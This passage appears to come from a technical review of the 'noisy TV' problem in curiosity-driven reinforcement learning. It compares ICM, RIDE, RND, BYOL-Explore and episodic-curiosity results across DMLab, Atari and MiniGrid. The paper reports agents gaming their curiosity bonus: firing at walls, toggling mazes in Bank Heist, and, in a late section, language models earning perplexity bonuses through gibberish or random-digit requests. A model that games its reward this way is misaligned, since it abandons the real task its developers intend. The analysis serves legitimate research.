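The features can encode a press without encoding the channel if something else in the observation shows that the press happened. If a light on the remote comes on after each press, one feature for the light is enough. The forward model can predict that feature perfectly because the light depends only on the action.

The features can also encode the channel without causing harm if the next channel is predictable. On a two-channel television where every press switches to the other channel, the inverse model can identify every press and the forward model can predict every picture, so the bonus falls to zero.

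A less obvious solution might come from how these systems represent a state. Pathak and colleagues combined each frame with the three before it, and Burda and colleagues also used stacks of four frames. A single stack contains both the old picture and the new one, so a feature could in principle record that the last two frames differ without recording what either shows.

On the 16-channel television, such a feature would be as useful to the inverse model as the full channel. The forward model would only have to predict whether a press brought up the same channel again, so the surprisal would fall from 4 bits to about 0.34. It would fall to zero if the television never showed the same channel twice in a row. With two random channels, the feature wouldn't help, because whether the picture changes is a coin flip and the surprisal stays at one bit.

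The inverse task does not favour either this feature or the full channel, since both lead to the same guesses. The forward model's error could favour one over the other if training also adjusts the features to reduce it. Pathak and colleagues trained the two models jointly, with a weight of 0.8 on the inverse error and 0.2 on the forward error, and *RIDE* (Raileanu and Rocktäschel, 2020) describes the feature network in their method as helping to minimize the forward error. Adjusting the features in this way favours predictable ones. On its own, it would favour features that never change, since those are the easiest to predict, so it has to be balanced against the inverse task.

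So better features may have been available in the Unity maze. The slow learning suggests that the network didn't find them quickly, if at all, but Burda and colleagues don't report what its features encoded.

### The same failure in *Mario* and *Space Invaders*

Mavor-Parker and colleagues interpreted the Unity result as showing that inverse dynamics features are vulnerable to action-triggered noise, and tested this in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*. They gave the agent in each game an extra action that replaced the next frame with a grid of small greyscale photographs. The game kept running behind the photographs and received one of its ordinary actions. The agents trained on the bonus alone, and the researchers used the game's own reward to measure how well the agents explored.

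Agents with inverse dynamics features did better than agents that predicted raw pixels when there was no extra action. When the action was added, both the agents with inverse dynamics features and those with an RND bonus were vulnerable to the noise. The game's reward is an imperfect measure of exploration, but in *Mario* it equals the distance covered, so a low reward means the agent did not get far.

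This is a harder test of the features than it might seem, because detecting the extra action required little information. Photographs look nothing like frames of *Mario*, so a single feature distinguishing the two would have identified the action every time, and the forward model could have predicted that feature perfectly.

A plausible explanation is that training did not penalize the feature network for encoding the photographs, even though encoding them did not help predict the agent's action. The network learns to respond to edges and shapes because they help it track the game. Photographs also contain edges and shapes, so each one activates many of the same features in a different pattern. The inverse model can ignore most of this activity and still predict the action, but the bonus depends on the error over all the features, including those it ignores. Mavor-Parker and colleagues did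 not inspect the features, so their experiment does not confirm this explanation.

Jarrett and colleagues write that inverse dynamics features can learn to filter out random noise but "may break down" when the noise depends on the action. Their caution is appropriate because the features can be safe when pressing the remote has a visible sign or a predictable result.

### Paying for change instead of surprise

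RIDE, short for Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration, keeps the features of Pathak and colleagues but changes what the agent gets paid for. Raileanu and Rocktäschel designed it for environments that are different in every episode, such as mazes with a new layout each time. The bonus is

$$r_t = \frac{\|\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\|_2}{\sqrt{N_{\text{ep}}(s_{t+1})}}$$

The numerator measures how much the features changed from one step to the next. In the denominator, $N_{\text{ep}}$ counts how many times the agent has visited the new state during the current episode. The forward model still helps train the features, but its error is no longer the bonus.

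The policy has its own internal representation, and the reward never trains the features. Raileanu and Rocktäschel point out that if it did, the system could raise its bonus by spreading the features farther apart, without any larger change in the environment.

The RIDE paper argues that its method is robust to noise for the same reason that Pathak and colleagues gave: nothing in training pushes the features to encode what the agent cannot influence, so unpredictable states produce no reward. A remote control is a counterexample here too, because each press changes the picture. If the features include the channel, that change increases the numerator of RIDE's reward, even when the agent knows exactly which channel is coming. An agent rewarded for change can therefore collect reward reliably from a two-channel television that always switches to the other channel, which would be harmless to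 an agent rewarded for prediction error.

This leaves the visit count to limit the bonus. Raileanu and Rocktäschel included it because they expected the agent to go back and forth between states with very different features, and a version without the count did that. In a maze with twelve rooms, it never visited more than about ten different states per episode, while the full method eventually visited about 100. This behaviour resembles the couch potato's but does not require randomness.

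The version without the count could still solve the easier tasks. Its training included an entropy term, which rewards the policy for staying somewhat random, and this sometimes let it escape the loop if it found the task reward. Without the entropy term, it either settled on a poor policy or failed completely. This somewhat supports the guess that randomness in the policy helped agents leave the television in the Unity maze.

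Raileanu and Rocktäschel tested RIDE with a noisy television in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. The agent had to cross seven rooms to reach a goal. The "television" was a ball that changed to a random colour whenever the agent took a particular action. They ran each method with five random seeds.

ICM's performance dropped because the agent was drawn to the ball, whose colour it couldn't predict. An agent rewarded for visit counts over all of training took longer to learn, probably because the changing ball created many new states. Mavor-Parker and colleagues later cite this work as showing that counts "reliably evade" noisy televisions, without mentioning the delay. Raileanu and Rocktäschel describe RIDE as robust to the problem.

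The drop in ICM is notable because the noise was small. MiniGrid describes each tile with three whole numbers, one of which gives the object's colour. The ball changed only that number, whereas the photographs in *Mario* replaced the whole frame.

It also casts doubt on the explanation for RIDE's success. ICM and RIDE train their features in the same way, so if ICM's features encoded the colour of the ball, RIDE's probably did too. In that case, something other than the features must have protected RIDE.

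One possible explanation is the visit count. MiniGrid has six colours, so after 96 colour changes in one spot, each colour has appeared about 16 times, and the count divides the bonus by about 4. The count does not reduce the bonus for new rooms.

Another candidate is that RIDE pays more for useful actions. Raileanu and Rocktäschel measured the average bonus for different actions in a seven-room maze:

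| Action | RIDE | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a door | 0.0490 | 0.0055 |
| Moving forward | 0.0181 | 0.0056 |
| Turning | 0.0071 | 0.0052 |

RIDE's bonus was almost three times as large for opening a door as for moving forward. ICM's bonus was nearly the same for everything, so even a slightly unpredictable ball could stand out. Because the two bonuses are on different scales, only the ratios within each column can be compared.

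The test gives little evidence about a television whose pictures never repeat, where counts give no protection. The count also resets in each episode, so even a ball with only six colours becomes a source of reward again. Raileanu and Rocktäschel regard it as an advantage that RIDE's bonus does not fade over training, and it is one in mazes that keep changing. But it also means that the bonus for pressing a button never disappears permanently.

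The RIDE paper acknowledges that the method might favour actions that change a lot and achieve nothing, and tests it in a grid with moving obstacles. Chasing the obstacles would have earned a large bonus, but the agent learned to avoid them. However, a collision in that task deducted 1 point and ended the episode, while changing the channel on a television usually carries no penalty except lost time. The paper suggests future research on algorithms that can tell desirable changes from undesirable ones, so that the agent avoids actions that have large effects but don't help with the task.

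## Ordinary actions that work like a remote control

Researchers built the televisions, colour-changing balls and noise layers described so far to test curious agents. Several ordinary games already contain an action whose results the agent's model can't predict, and curious agents have found these actions without anyone planning it. In some games the result is random. In others it follows fixed rules that the model never learns, which also keeps the bonus high.

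### Firing at walls

Savinov and colleagues trained agents in DMLab, a 3D simulator that builds a maze with a new layout and wall textures for every episode. An episode lasts two minutes of game time, or 1,800 steps. Each time the agent reaches the goal, it gets a reward of +10 and reappears somewhere else, where it can look for the goal again. Eight of its nine actions move or turn it, and the ninth fires a laser-like gadget.

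Firing is useless in these mazes. The agents had the firing gadget only because earlier work on DMLab included it in every task. Savinov and colleagues point out that they did not search for an action that would make the older method fail.

Savinov and colleagues compared several agents, including one with the ICM bonus. In the harder mazes, they saw that this agent had learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition. Savinov and Lillicrap describe it as persistently tagging the wall instead of exploring.

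Inverse dynamics features are unlikely to prevent this, because the visible effect of a shot helps the inverse model identify the action. The settings make the result a little more surprising, though. Savinov and colleagues list a "forward inverse ratio" of 0.96 for ICM in DMLab, compared with 0.2 in their *Doom* mazes. If this ratio is the weight on the forward error, as it probably is, given the value of 0.2, training favoured predictable features much more strongly than in the original method, and the agent still learned to fire.

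The effect of a shot is predictable in principle, unlike the result of switching to a random channel. Savinov and Lillicrap write that it is too hard to predict in practice, because doing so apparently requires a deeper knowledge of physics than a standard agent has. The remaining prediction error therefore comes from the model's limits rather than from randomness in the game.

### Taking the gun away

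Savinov and colleagues also removed the goal reward to see how much of the maze each agent would cover without it. They divided the floor into cells and scored each agent in proportion to the number of different cells it entered in an episode. The scores below are averages over 30 runs, with the reported standard deviations.

| Agent | All nine actions | Without firing |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 191 ± 12 | 217 ± 19 |
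| ICM bonus | 72 ± 2 | 87 ± 3 |
| Bonus for entering new cells | 796 ± 2 | 795 ± 3 |

The agent in the last row had an unfair advantage because its bonus used its true position in the maze. The agent in the first row had no reward, only a small term in its learning algorithm that favours varied actions, so it probably wandered more or less at random.

The ICM agent covered 62% less area than this wandering agent. Its coverage rose early in training and then fell, as we would expect if the agent first collects the bonus for unfamiliar places and then turns to whatever still earns one. Firing was even more prominent here than in the mazes with a goal.

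With firing removed, the ICM agent's coverage rose only from 72 to 87, and the agent without a bonus improved as well. ICM's coverage went from 38% of the wandering agent's to 40%, which suggests that firing wasn't the whole problem.

After watching videos of the agent without the gun, Savinov and colleagues suggested that it got stuck near walls with varied textures. Close to a wall, a small movement can change most of the view, so the next picture is harder to predict. They did not test this hypothesis. The textures also change in every episode, which may have kept the walls from becoming familiar.

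If this explanation is right, the agent had at least two ways to make its own model's predictions fail, and it used the second when it lost the first. The second required only moving and turning, so it is hard to fix the problem by finding and deleting suspicious actions in a game.

The settings may also partly explain why the ICM agent did poorly on its bonus alone. Savinov and colleagues tuned every method in a maze with a goal reward and then reused those settings.

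Firing did less harm when there was a goal to find. The ICM bonus still helped a little in the harder mazes, even though the agent wasted time shooting. In mazes where the agent never started in the same room as the goal, the ICM agent averaged 11.2 points per episode, or slightly more than one goal, and the agent without a bonus averaged 8.6. In mazes with doors, the ICM agent averaged 2.7 and the other agent 1.5. The ICM agent did worse only in the easiest maze, where it averaged 23.8 and the other agent 27.0. An agent with a bonus for new cells did much better than both, averaging 54.3 when it started away from the goal.

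The same implementation of ICM learned to reach the goal every time in the nine-room *Doom* maze, even from the farthest room. It had only three actions there, all for moving or turning. But the maze also keeps the same layout in every episode, so the lack of a gun may not fully explain its success.

### A sound that comes too late

Dean, Tulsiani and Gupta (2020), in *See, Hear, Explore*, found a similar habit in the Atari game *Alien*, although their bonus does not involve predicting the future. They train a network to classify whether a picture and a short sound clip belong together. Half of the training examples are real pairs. In the other half, the sound comes from a different moment in the same stretch of play. For a real pair, the agent's bonus is $-\log D$, where $D$ is the probability the network assigns to the pair being real. The bonus is zero when $D = 1$ and one bit when $D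 = 1/2$, which is equivalent to a random guess.

Dean and colleagues hoped their method would solve the couch-potato problem. Their example is a button that randomly plays one of three sounds. A prediction-error agent would keep getting a curiosity bonus from the button forever, but their network could learn that all three sounds go with the button, and the bonus would disappear.

In *Alien*, the agent instead found a sound that follows a rule. The game plays it, after a slight delay, when the character passes quickly from one side of the screen to the other. The delay makes it hard to match the sound to the picture, and the agent learned to repeat the crossing continuously.

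The network received only a fifteenth of a second of sound at a time, which may have been too short for it to link the sound to the crossing. A longer clip might have fixed this. A prediction-error agent without sound would not have had this problem, so whether an action works as a remote control depends on the bonus as well as the game.

### Bank Heist, where the trap scores points

In the Atari game *Bank Heist*, the player drives a getaway car through a maze, robs banks and avoids the police. The player can drive off the side of the screen into another maze, and can drop dynamite to destroy police cars.

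Mavor-Parker and colleagues noticed from videos of earlier curious agents that an agent can get stuck in the Atari game Bank Heist by triggering events it can't predict. Banks reappear in unpredictable places whenever the car enters or leaves a maze, and the agent can't predict when the dynamite it drops will explode. When they trained an agent with inverse dynamics features on its curiosity bonus alone, it kept driving in and out of the maze while dropping dynamite.

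Both actions work like a remote control, though the agent has to drive to the edge of the screen to use one of them. As Mavor-Parker and colleagues note, Atari games are deterministic, so the results may only look random to a model whose only input is the screen.

The trap also raised the agent's score. Banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, so the agent robbed them without driving anywhere. Mavor-Parker and colleagues measured how many pixels of the maze the car crossed in an average episode to find out whether the agent was exploring. Coverage fell sharply just as the score began to rise. A variant that subtracts its estimate of the noise from the bonus covered more of the maze but scored poorly.

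Jarrett and colleagues measured exploration by the game's score and found the opposite pattern. In their experiment, BYOL-Explore made little progress, which they attribute to the same banks and bombs. BYOL-Hindsight, a variant whose bonus leaves out what the agent could not have predicted, scored far higher.

Both papers show the scores of their trapped agents only as curves, but Jarrett and colleagues give figures for BYOL-Hindsight. After 1.2 million training steps, it earned almost 20,000 points per episode when they added the game's score to its reward, and about 2,000 with only its bonus. The agent with only the bonus later overtook the one that also received the score. Jarrett and colleagues suggest that the score led the agent to stay in each city to rob more banks and destroy more police cars, which increased its risk of getting caught or running out of fuel. An agent rewarded only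 for finding new mazes robs just enough banks to refuel and moves on.

The trapped agent scores well in one paper and badly in the other. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two agents use different features and learning algorithms and may have fallen into different habits. An agent that drives in and out of a maze will sometimes have a bank appear on top of it, while an agent that mostly drops dynamite may score very little. Only Mavor-Parker and colleagues measured where the car went, so their evidence that the agent stopped exploring is much stronger. A low score alone could also come from an agent that explores but keeps getting caught.

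Their result also suggests that a game's score, which many experiments use to measure curiosity, can be misleading. Mavor-Parker and colleagues believe that the score tracks exploration well in *Mario* and *Space Invaders*, but in *Bank Heist* it would have led them to prefer the trapped agent.

### How sticky actions create chance

Testers can also add a remote control to a game by accident. A deterministic game always responds the same way to the same moves, so an agent could do well by memorizing a sequence of them. Sticky actions are a standard way to prevent this. At each step, there is a probability $\varsigma$, called the stickiness, that the game repeats the previous action instead of taking the agent's new one.

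Suppose the game has just moved the character left. If the agent chooses left again, the character moves left whether or not the action sticks, so stickiness adds no uncertainty. If the agent chooses right, the character moves right with probability $1-\varsigma$ and left with probability $\varsigma$. As long as the two moves lead to different pictures, the entropy of the result is

$$H(\varsigma) = -\varsigma\log_2\varsigma - (1-\varsigma)\log_2(1-\varsigma)$$

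Even an agent with a perfect model of the game still gets an average bonus each time it switches actions. This bonus is 0.81 bits with a stickiness of 0.25, a common setting, and 0.47 bits with 0.1, the value that Jarrett and colleagues used in *Bank Heist*.

These are upper limits, since some switches make no difference. If the joystick has no effect while a character is in mid-air, for example, the extra bonus is zero whichever direction the game executes.

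If the agent can see from the picture which action the game executed, it can choose a different one at every step and collect the full amount each time. The character might appear to twitch on the spot. This remote control is much weaker than the 16-channel television, which gives 4 bits per press, but the agent can use it anywhere. It would also become attractive fairly soon. In the earlier example, each room gives 10 bits on the first visit and half as much on each return, so the fifth visit gives 0.625 bits, less than a single switch at a stickiness of 0.25.

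With a squared-error bonus, the size of the difference between the two results matters too. Suppose the features of the two possible pictures are a distance $d$ apart. The best single guess lies between them, and its average squared error is

$$\varsigma(1-\varsigma)\,d^2$$

This is about $0.19\,d^2$ at a stickiness of 0.25 and $0.09\,d^2$ at 0.1. In an empty room, moving left instead of right changes the picture only slightly, so $d$ is small. At the edge of a pit, a late jump can kill the character and restart it somewhere else, so $d$ may be much larger. The agent can therefore earn a larger bonus by switching actions where the timing matters.

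BYOL-Explore can reward an agent several times for one stuck action. The version that Jarrett and colleagues used in Atari games predicts up to eight steps ahead, based on the actions the agent chose. The bonus for each picture is the sum of the errors of all the predictions made about it. If an action sticks, the character ends up slightly out of place and may stay that way for several steps. Every prediction that started before the stuck action can then be wrong about each picture from those steps.

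With sticky actions, the bonus in a familiar place no longer falls to zero, so the agent has less reason to leave. Sticky actions don't by themselves make twitching more rewarding than exploring, because an agent earns the same bonus when it switches actions to get through a room full of traps.

An RND bonus should be less sensitive to sticky actions, because when the environment repeats the previous action, the character usually continues what it was doing, and the agent has probably seen the resulting image many times.

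### Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions

Jarrett and colleagues tested BYOL-Explore and BYOL-Hindsight in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which is largely deterministic unless testers add randomness. They ran each agent three times and counted the different rooms it discovered over all of training.

Without sticky actions, the two agents did about equally well. With sticky actions, BYOL-Explore made no progress from the start when it had only its bonus, and only marginal progress when the researchers added the game's score. BYOL-Hindsight still discovered most of the rooms with or without the score.

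The comparison is fairly clean because the researchers changed only the stickiness of the game's actions. But sticky actions make the game harder as well as less predictable. An agent that chooses to jump at the right moment may still die because the game repeated its previous action.

The results for BYOL-Hindsight give a rough idea of how much difficulty sticky actions add. With them, it discovered around 25% fewer rooms and its average score fell by around 75%. Jarrett and colleagues explain that the agent still reached later rooms at some point during training but spent most of its time in the earlier ones. If the added difficulty reduces the number of rooms an agent discovers by about a quarter, it probably can't explain why BYOL-Explore stalled completely.

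Jarrett and colleagues also measured how much of the game remained unpredictable. While training BYOL-Hindsight, they trained an ordinary predictor on the same experience and compared it with a network that also got information about the part of the outcome that couldn't be known in advance. The ordinary predictor had a higher error than the other network when actions were sticky, but about the same error when they weren't, as we would expect if stickiness creates a noise floor. The researchers warn that these errors are hard to interpret, because the features and the agent's behaviour both change during training.

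It is less clear what BYOL-Explore was doing while it stalled. The derivation suggests that it repeatedly switched actions wherever the timing made a visible difference, but Jarrett and colleagues report only rooms and points, not which actions the agent chose. An agent that kept dying in the first room would produce the same flat curve. Counting how often the agent changed its action, with and without stickiness, would help settle this.

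Jarrett and colleagues tested both agents with sticky actions in ten Atari games that are hard to explore, and BYOL-Hindsight did better in the large majority. They ran each agent only once per game, so the results for individual games may partly reflect luck.

Another test on *Montezuma's Revenge* turned every action into a kind of remote control. Noise covered the screen and drifted from frame to frame, in much larger steps after even-numbered actions than after odd-numbered ones. Because each frame's noise carried over into the next, the agent's features could not easily ignore it. BYOL-Explore's performance again dropped sharply, while BYOL-Hindsight was more resilient.

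### Jumping around a skull

A curious agent can repeat a strange action without being attracted to randomness. In their RND paper, Burda and colleagues describe an agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* that had collected all the points it could reliably get and then kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull that kills the character on contact.

This looks much like the couch potato with its remote control, but even if a jump's outcome were random, an RND bonus would fade once all the possible pictures were familiar. Burda and colleagues suggest that the agent was drawn to danger because dangerous situations are hard to reach, so it had seen fewer of them than safe ones.

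Their record of the bonus during a single episode supports this. The agent passed through 17 rooms, and many spikes in its bonus coincided with notable events. Burda and colleagues labelled eight of the spikes as narrow escapes from an enemy, four as lost lives and three as difficult obstacles. The biggest spike came when the agent picked up a torch for the first time. The smaller ones came from relatively rare events that the agent had already experienced several times.

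If rarity is the explanation, the bonus should shrink as the agent keeps jumping, because each jump makes the situation less rare. But this could take a long time. Suppose the character and the skull can each be in 40 positions and a jump has 20 stages. There are then up to 32,000 different pictures, and the agent sees only a few of them in a single jump. The skull would resemble a television with a large but finite number of channels.

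The agent may also have taken more risks because of how it valued future bonuses. Burda and colleagues got better exploration when the agent counted bonuses it expected to earn after the current game ended, since it could still find new things in the next one. Dying then only delays the agent while it gets back through the familiar rooms. If the expected bonus stopped at "game over", the agent would have more to lose from a risky jump.

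None of this rules out chance. With sticky actions, a jump can come late and lead to an unusual near miss, and RND rewards unusual pictures. A simple check would be to run the same agent without sticky actions. If it still danced around the skull, the cause would have to be rarity or something else that doesn't depend on random actions.

### Language models and their own tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action. Developers can give the model a bonus for varied or unlikely text so that it doesn't settle too early on one way of answering. *CDE: Curiosity-Driven Exploration for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, uses a bonus based on perplexity, which is $2^h$, where $h$ is the average surprisal of the model's tokens in bits.

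Such a model earns a bonus for output that it could not have predicted with certainty, but this does not give it a built-in television. The uncertainty is about which token the model will choose. Once it has chosen, the next state is the old text with the new token at the end. A prediction-error bonus takes the action as given, so here it would be zero.

A bonus for unpredictable observations makes the agent repeat whichever action produces them, as the ICM agent did with its gun, whereas a bonus for random actions makes it spread its choices more evenly. Savinov and colleagues also gave their agents a small bonus for random actions, and note that it could cause some firing. But an agent that chose evenly among the nine actions would fire only about once every nine steps.

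A bonus for improbable tokens can still reward a language model for becoming more random. The entropy of a random television channel is fixed, but training can raise the entropy of the model's own choices. If the model picks each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the average surprisal is about 15.6 bits per token, and the text is gibberish.

Whether gibberish earns the model more than a correct answer depends on the size of the bonus and on whether the designer averages or sums the surprisal. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and has almost no surprisal. If the bonus is $\beta$ times the average surprisal per token, gibberish earns more only if $\beta$ is above about 0.064. If the bonus instead uses the total surprisal, 1,000 tokens of gibberish can earn $15{,}600\,\beta$, so any $\beta$ above about 0.000064 is enough. When the model can't solve the problem at all,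 it has no task reward to lose, so even a tiny bonus favours more random text. An agent that hasn't yet found the goal of its maze is in a similar position.

A language model could get something closer to a real remote control if it received observations from outside, such as the output of a program. If its developers rewarded it for the surprisal of that output, the model could request random digits and earn a reward of about 3.32 bits for each one, however many it had already seen. A bonus for varied actions would instead discourage this behaviour, because the model could make the same request every time.

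## Bonuses that compare the present with the past

A surprisal bonus depends on what the agent expected, so a random result always earns some bonus. Savinov and colleagues tried to avoid this with episodic curiosity, a method that compares each observation with what the agent has already seen. The agent earns a bonus for an observation that would take several steps to reach from anything it remembers. Changing the channel takes one step, so it should earn little, however unpredictable the channel is.

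### How the memory works

The agent starts each episode with an empty memory. At every step, a neural network compares the current observation with each one in memory and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The number is close to 1 if the network judges that the two are within a few steps of each other (five in the main experiments). The bonus is

$$b = \alpha(\beta - C)$$

where $C$ is the similarity between the current observation and the memory as a whole, and the designer picks $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In the DMLab mazes, $\alpha$ was 0.03 and $\beta$ was 0.5, so the bonus ranged from +0.015 for a completely new observation to −0.015 for a completely familiar one. Over an episode of 1,800 steps, an agent that always found something new would collect 27, nearly three times the reward for reaching the goal once. The agent stores an observation only if its bonus is positive, and the memory holds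 200.

The network learns from pairs of observations from the same episode. Pairs at most five steps apart count as near, and pairs much farther apart count as far. Savinov and colleagues tried two versions. The pre-trained version learns from 2.5 million steps of random actions before the agent starts training, and then stays fixed. The online version learns from the agent's own behaviour, with a new round of training every 720,000 steps.

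Savinov and colleagues set $C$ to the 90th percentile of an observation's similarities to the stored memories, so about 20 of the 200 memories have to look close before the observation counts as familiar. The highest similarity to any single memory is a more obvious choice, but a few bad comparisons can distort it. The network classified about 93% of test pairs correctly. If it made errors at the same rate against a full memory, about 14 of the 200 comparisons would be wrong, and a new room would nearly always look close to at least one memory.

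### Why a channel change should earn little

The argument from distance is that the pictures before and after a press are one step apart. This would hold for any number of channels, and even for white noise that never repeats. But the network has to learn from experience that the two pictures are close, which is why the pre-training used the same set of actions as the later task. The training data can matter a great deal. In the goalless maze, the agent scored 43 for coverage when the network had trained in a single room with unchanging wall textures, compared with 475 when the network had trained in the maze itself.

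In that maze the agent also had the useless gun that had distracted the ICM agent. Removing the gun raised the pre-trained agent's coverage only from 475 to 492, and the agent's behaviour in the videos looked like reasonable exploration.

Savinov and Lillicrap give a different argument in their post, based on the limited number of channels. After enough presses, every show is in memory, so even a randomly chosen one is familiar. If the channels are equally likely, an agent needs an average of 5.5 presses to see all of them when there are three, about 29 when there are ten, and about 120 when there are thirty. If each channel gave the full bonus once, the total for thirty channels would be 0.45 per episode, less than a twentieth of the reward for one goal. The memory starts empty in each episode, so the agent can collect this small amount every time.

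The percentile weakens both arguments. Twenty memories have to look close, so being one step from a single memory is not enough. And if the network compared only the channels, thirty equally common channels would each fill about seven of the 200 places in memory, too few for any of them to count as familiar. The actual comparisons are less strict, because they give a number instead of a yes or no and take the rest of the view into account. Savinov and Lillicrap show that the agent loses reward when it runs in circles, so it does recognize places it has visited.

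### Televisions on the agent's display

Savinov and colleagues tested these arguments with their television, which filled the lower right quarter of the agent's view. It showed the noise that changed at every step, the noise that changed only on a press, or animal images from sets of 3, 10 and 30, with each press picking one at random.

They ran each agent 30 times for 20 million steps. These are the average scores in the maze where the agent sometimes starts in the same room as the goal, with 10 points for each visit to the goal:

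| Agent | No TV | 3 images | 10 images | 30 images | Noise at every step | Noise on a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 27.0 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 11.6 | 9.8 |
| ICM | 23.8 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Episodic, pre-trained | 26.2 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 13.1 | 18.7 | 14.8 |
| Episodic, online | 41.6 | 24.3 | 26.6 | 18.5 | 28.2 | 18.9 |
| Bonus for new cells | 56.7 | 37.7 | 37.1 | 37.4 | 38.8 | 39.3 |

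And these are the scores when the agent never starts in the same room as the goal:

| Agent | No TV | 3 images | 10 images | 30 images | Noise at every step | Noise on a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 8.6 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| ICM | 11.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Episodic, pre-trained | 24.7 | 13.8 | 10.2 | 7.4 | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| Episodic, online | 40.5 | 20.5 | 17.8 | 16.8 | 26.0 | 12.5 |
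| Bonus for new cells | 54.3 | 35.4 | 35.9 | 36.3 | 35.5 | 35.4 |

Savinov and colleagues conclude that their method is reasonably robust. With every television, both episodic versions beat ICM and the agent without a bonus, though the pre-trained version only narrowly beat the agent without a bonus when the television had 30 images in the harder maze (7.4 against 6.3). ICM did worse than the agent without a bonus in all ten tests with a television.

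### How much of the loss comes from curiosity

In the easier maze, adding the television lowered the score of even the agent without a curiosity bonus, from 27.0 to between 8.5 and 11.6. That agent had no bonus to draw it to the television, but the television hid a quarter of its view, and it had to learn to steer by the rest while part of its input kept changing. A drop in a curious agent's score therefore doesn't measure how much time it spent changing channels.

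The agent with a bonus for new cells is a better comparison, because it is good at finding the goal and its bonus depends only on where it stands. In both mazes, it lost about a third of its score with every television, whether the pictures were animals or noise and whether or not the agent had a button.

With noise at every step, the online episodic agent also lost about a third of its score (32% in the easier maze and 36% in the harder one), so its bonus may have been largely unaffected. When only a button press produced noise, the agent lost 55% and 69%. This is fairly good evidence that the button caused a problem of its own. The agent without a bonus also did a little worse with the button, so having an extra useless action could explain part of the loss. However, the agent with the bonus for new cells did no worse with the button.

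The pre-trained version shows a similar but smaller difference, with losses of 29% and 46% for noise at every step and 44% and 54% for noise on a press.

ICM, however, scored almost the same with both kinds of noise, with 7.7 and 7.6 in the easier maze and 6.0 and 5.7 in the harder one. This doesn't fit the argument that triggered noise attracts an agent and passive noise cancels out. ICM may already have been doing so badly that a second distraction could do little more harm. If these mazes kept the standard set of actions, the agent could fire at walls regardless of the television, and switching from the gun to the remote would hardly change its score. Savinov and colleagues do not report how often any agent used either action.

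The effect of the number of images is also hard to interpret. In the harder maze, going from 3 to 30 images cut the pre-trained agent's score by 46% and barely changed the score of the agent without a bonus, as we would expect if more images made the bonus less reliable. In the easier maze, the pre-trained agent's score fell by 34%, but the score of the agent without a bonus also fell by 26%.

More images could hurt because the agent carries the television with it. Suppose the network can tell apart 50 places in the maze and treats each combination of place and image as different. Then 3 images give 150 combinations, which fit in the memory, but 30 images give 1,500. So a limited set of channels fills the memory quickly only when the television stays in one place or the network ignores it.

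If a full memory is the agent's main protection, noise should be worse for it than a set of 30 images, because noise never repeats. But the pre-trained agent did slightly better with triggered noise than with 30 images in both mazes. The online agent did about equally well with noise and images in the easier maze, and worse with noise in the harder one. Random pixels may be easier for a network to ignore than pictures of animals, which have edges and shapes like the rest of the maze.

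### The television as a clock

Triggered noise may have done more harm than passive noise because of how the network learns about distance. Pixels that change at every step differ between any two observations, whether the pair is near or far, so they carry no information about distance and the network can learn to ignore them.

If the pixels change only when the agent presses the remote, two observations with the same pattern are probably close together in time, and two with different patterns are more likely to be far apart. The network can therefore use the pattern to estimate how much time separates two observations. A press then makes the agent seem farther from its memories than it is, so the agent receives a bonus.

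How strong this clue is depends on how often the agent presses. Suppose the near pairs are one to five steps apart in equal numbers, and the far pairs are so far apart that the pattern has always changed in between. We can then compare how often the pattern differs in the two kinds of pair:

| Steps on which the agent presses | How many times likelier a changed pattern is in far pairs |
|---|---|
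| 1% | 34 |
| 10% | 3.8 |
| 50% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1 |

An agent that picks evenly among ten actions presses on 10% of its steps, so the pre-trained network would learn and keep a moderate link between a changed pattern and distance. The online network learns from the current policy. If the agent rarely presses, the network learns that a changed pattern is strong evidence of distance, and the next press earns a large bonus. The agent then presses more often, until further training removes that link and the bonus shrinks again. Pressing would rise and fall during training instead of disappearing, which could be why the online version lost more.

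One could test this conjecture by measuring how often the agent presses and the similarity just before and after a press. The same effect could occur with the animal images, because they also stay on the screen until the agent changes them.

EDT (Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance), published by Jiang and colleagues in 2025, has similar trouble with random pictures. Its bonus is the distance between the new observation and the closest one in memory. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* tested it on images of handwritten digits. One transition always led from a 0 to the same 0, and the other led from a 1 to a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. EDT kept giving the random transition a higher bonus.

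In the same paper's three-room maze, EDT explored more than any other method when there was no noise, reaching about 1,276 of the 2,176 places. It did worse when the idle action displayed random photographs. The paper's explanation is that a method can't recognize noise until its memory holds varied observations, and early on nearly everything looks new. Both EDT and episodic curiosity start each episode with an empty memory, so the problem can recur.

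### RND with few channels and with fresh pixels

RND also compares the present with the past, but it keeps its record in the predictor's weights instead of a list. This record lasts from one episode to the next. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the remote control's effect on inverse dynamics features motivated RND.

Burda and colleagues illustrated the idea with handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, varying the proportions but not the total number of images. They then measured its error on new images of the other digit. The error was smaller when the training set had more examples of that digit, so training on similar images was enough to lower the error on new ones.

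After 1,600 presses on the 16-channel television, each channel has appeared about 100 times, which gives the predictor plenty of examples. The bonus for pressing should therefore fade permanently, while an episodic agent would have to refill its memory in every episode.

Screens of random pixels lack the similarity that helped the predictor with the digits. On the television with 200 random pixels, two screens differ in about 100 pixels on average. Even after a million presses, the chance that any earlier screen differs from the next one in 50 pixels or fewer is less than one in a million. So the predictor has to produce the right output for each new screen after training on screens that are not much like it.

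Learning to copy the fixed random target network is difficult but not impossible. If the target were just a weighted sum of the 200 pixels plus a constant, 201 suitable screens would be enough to determine it completely. Real target networks are more complicated. Burda and colleagues point out that the designer can make the predictor large enough to copy the target, but a lack of similar examples or imperfect training can still keep the error high.

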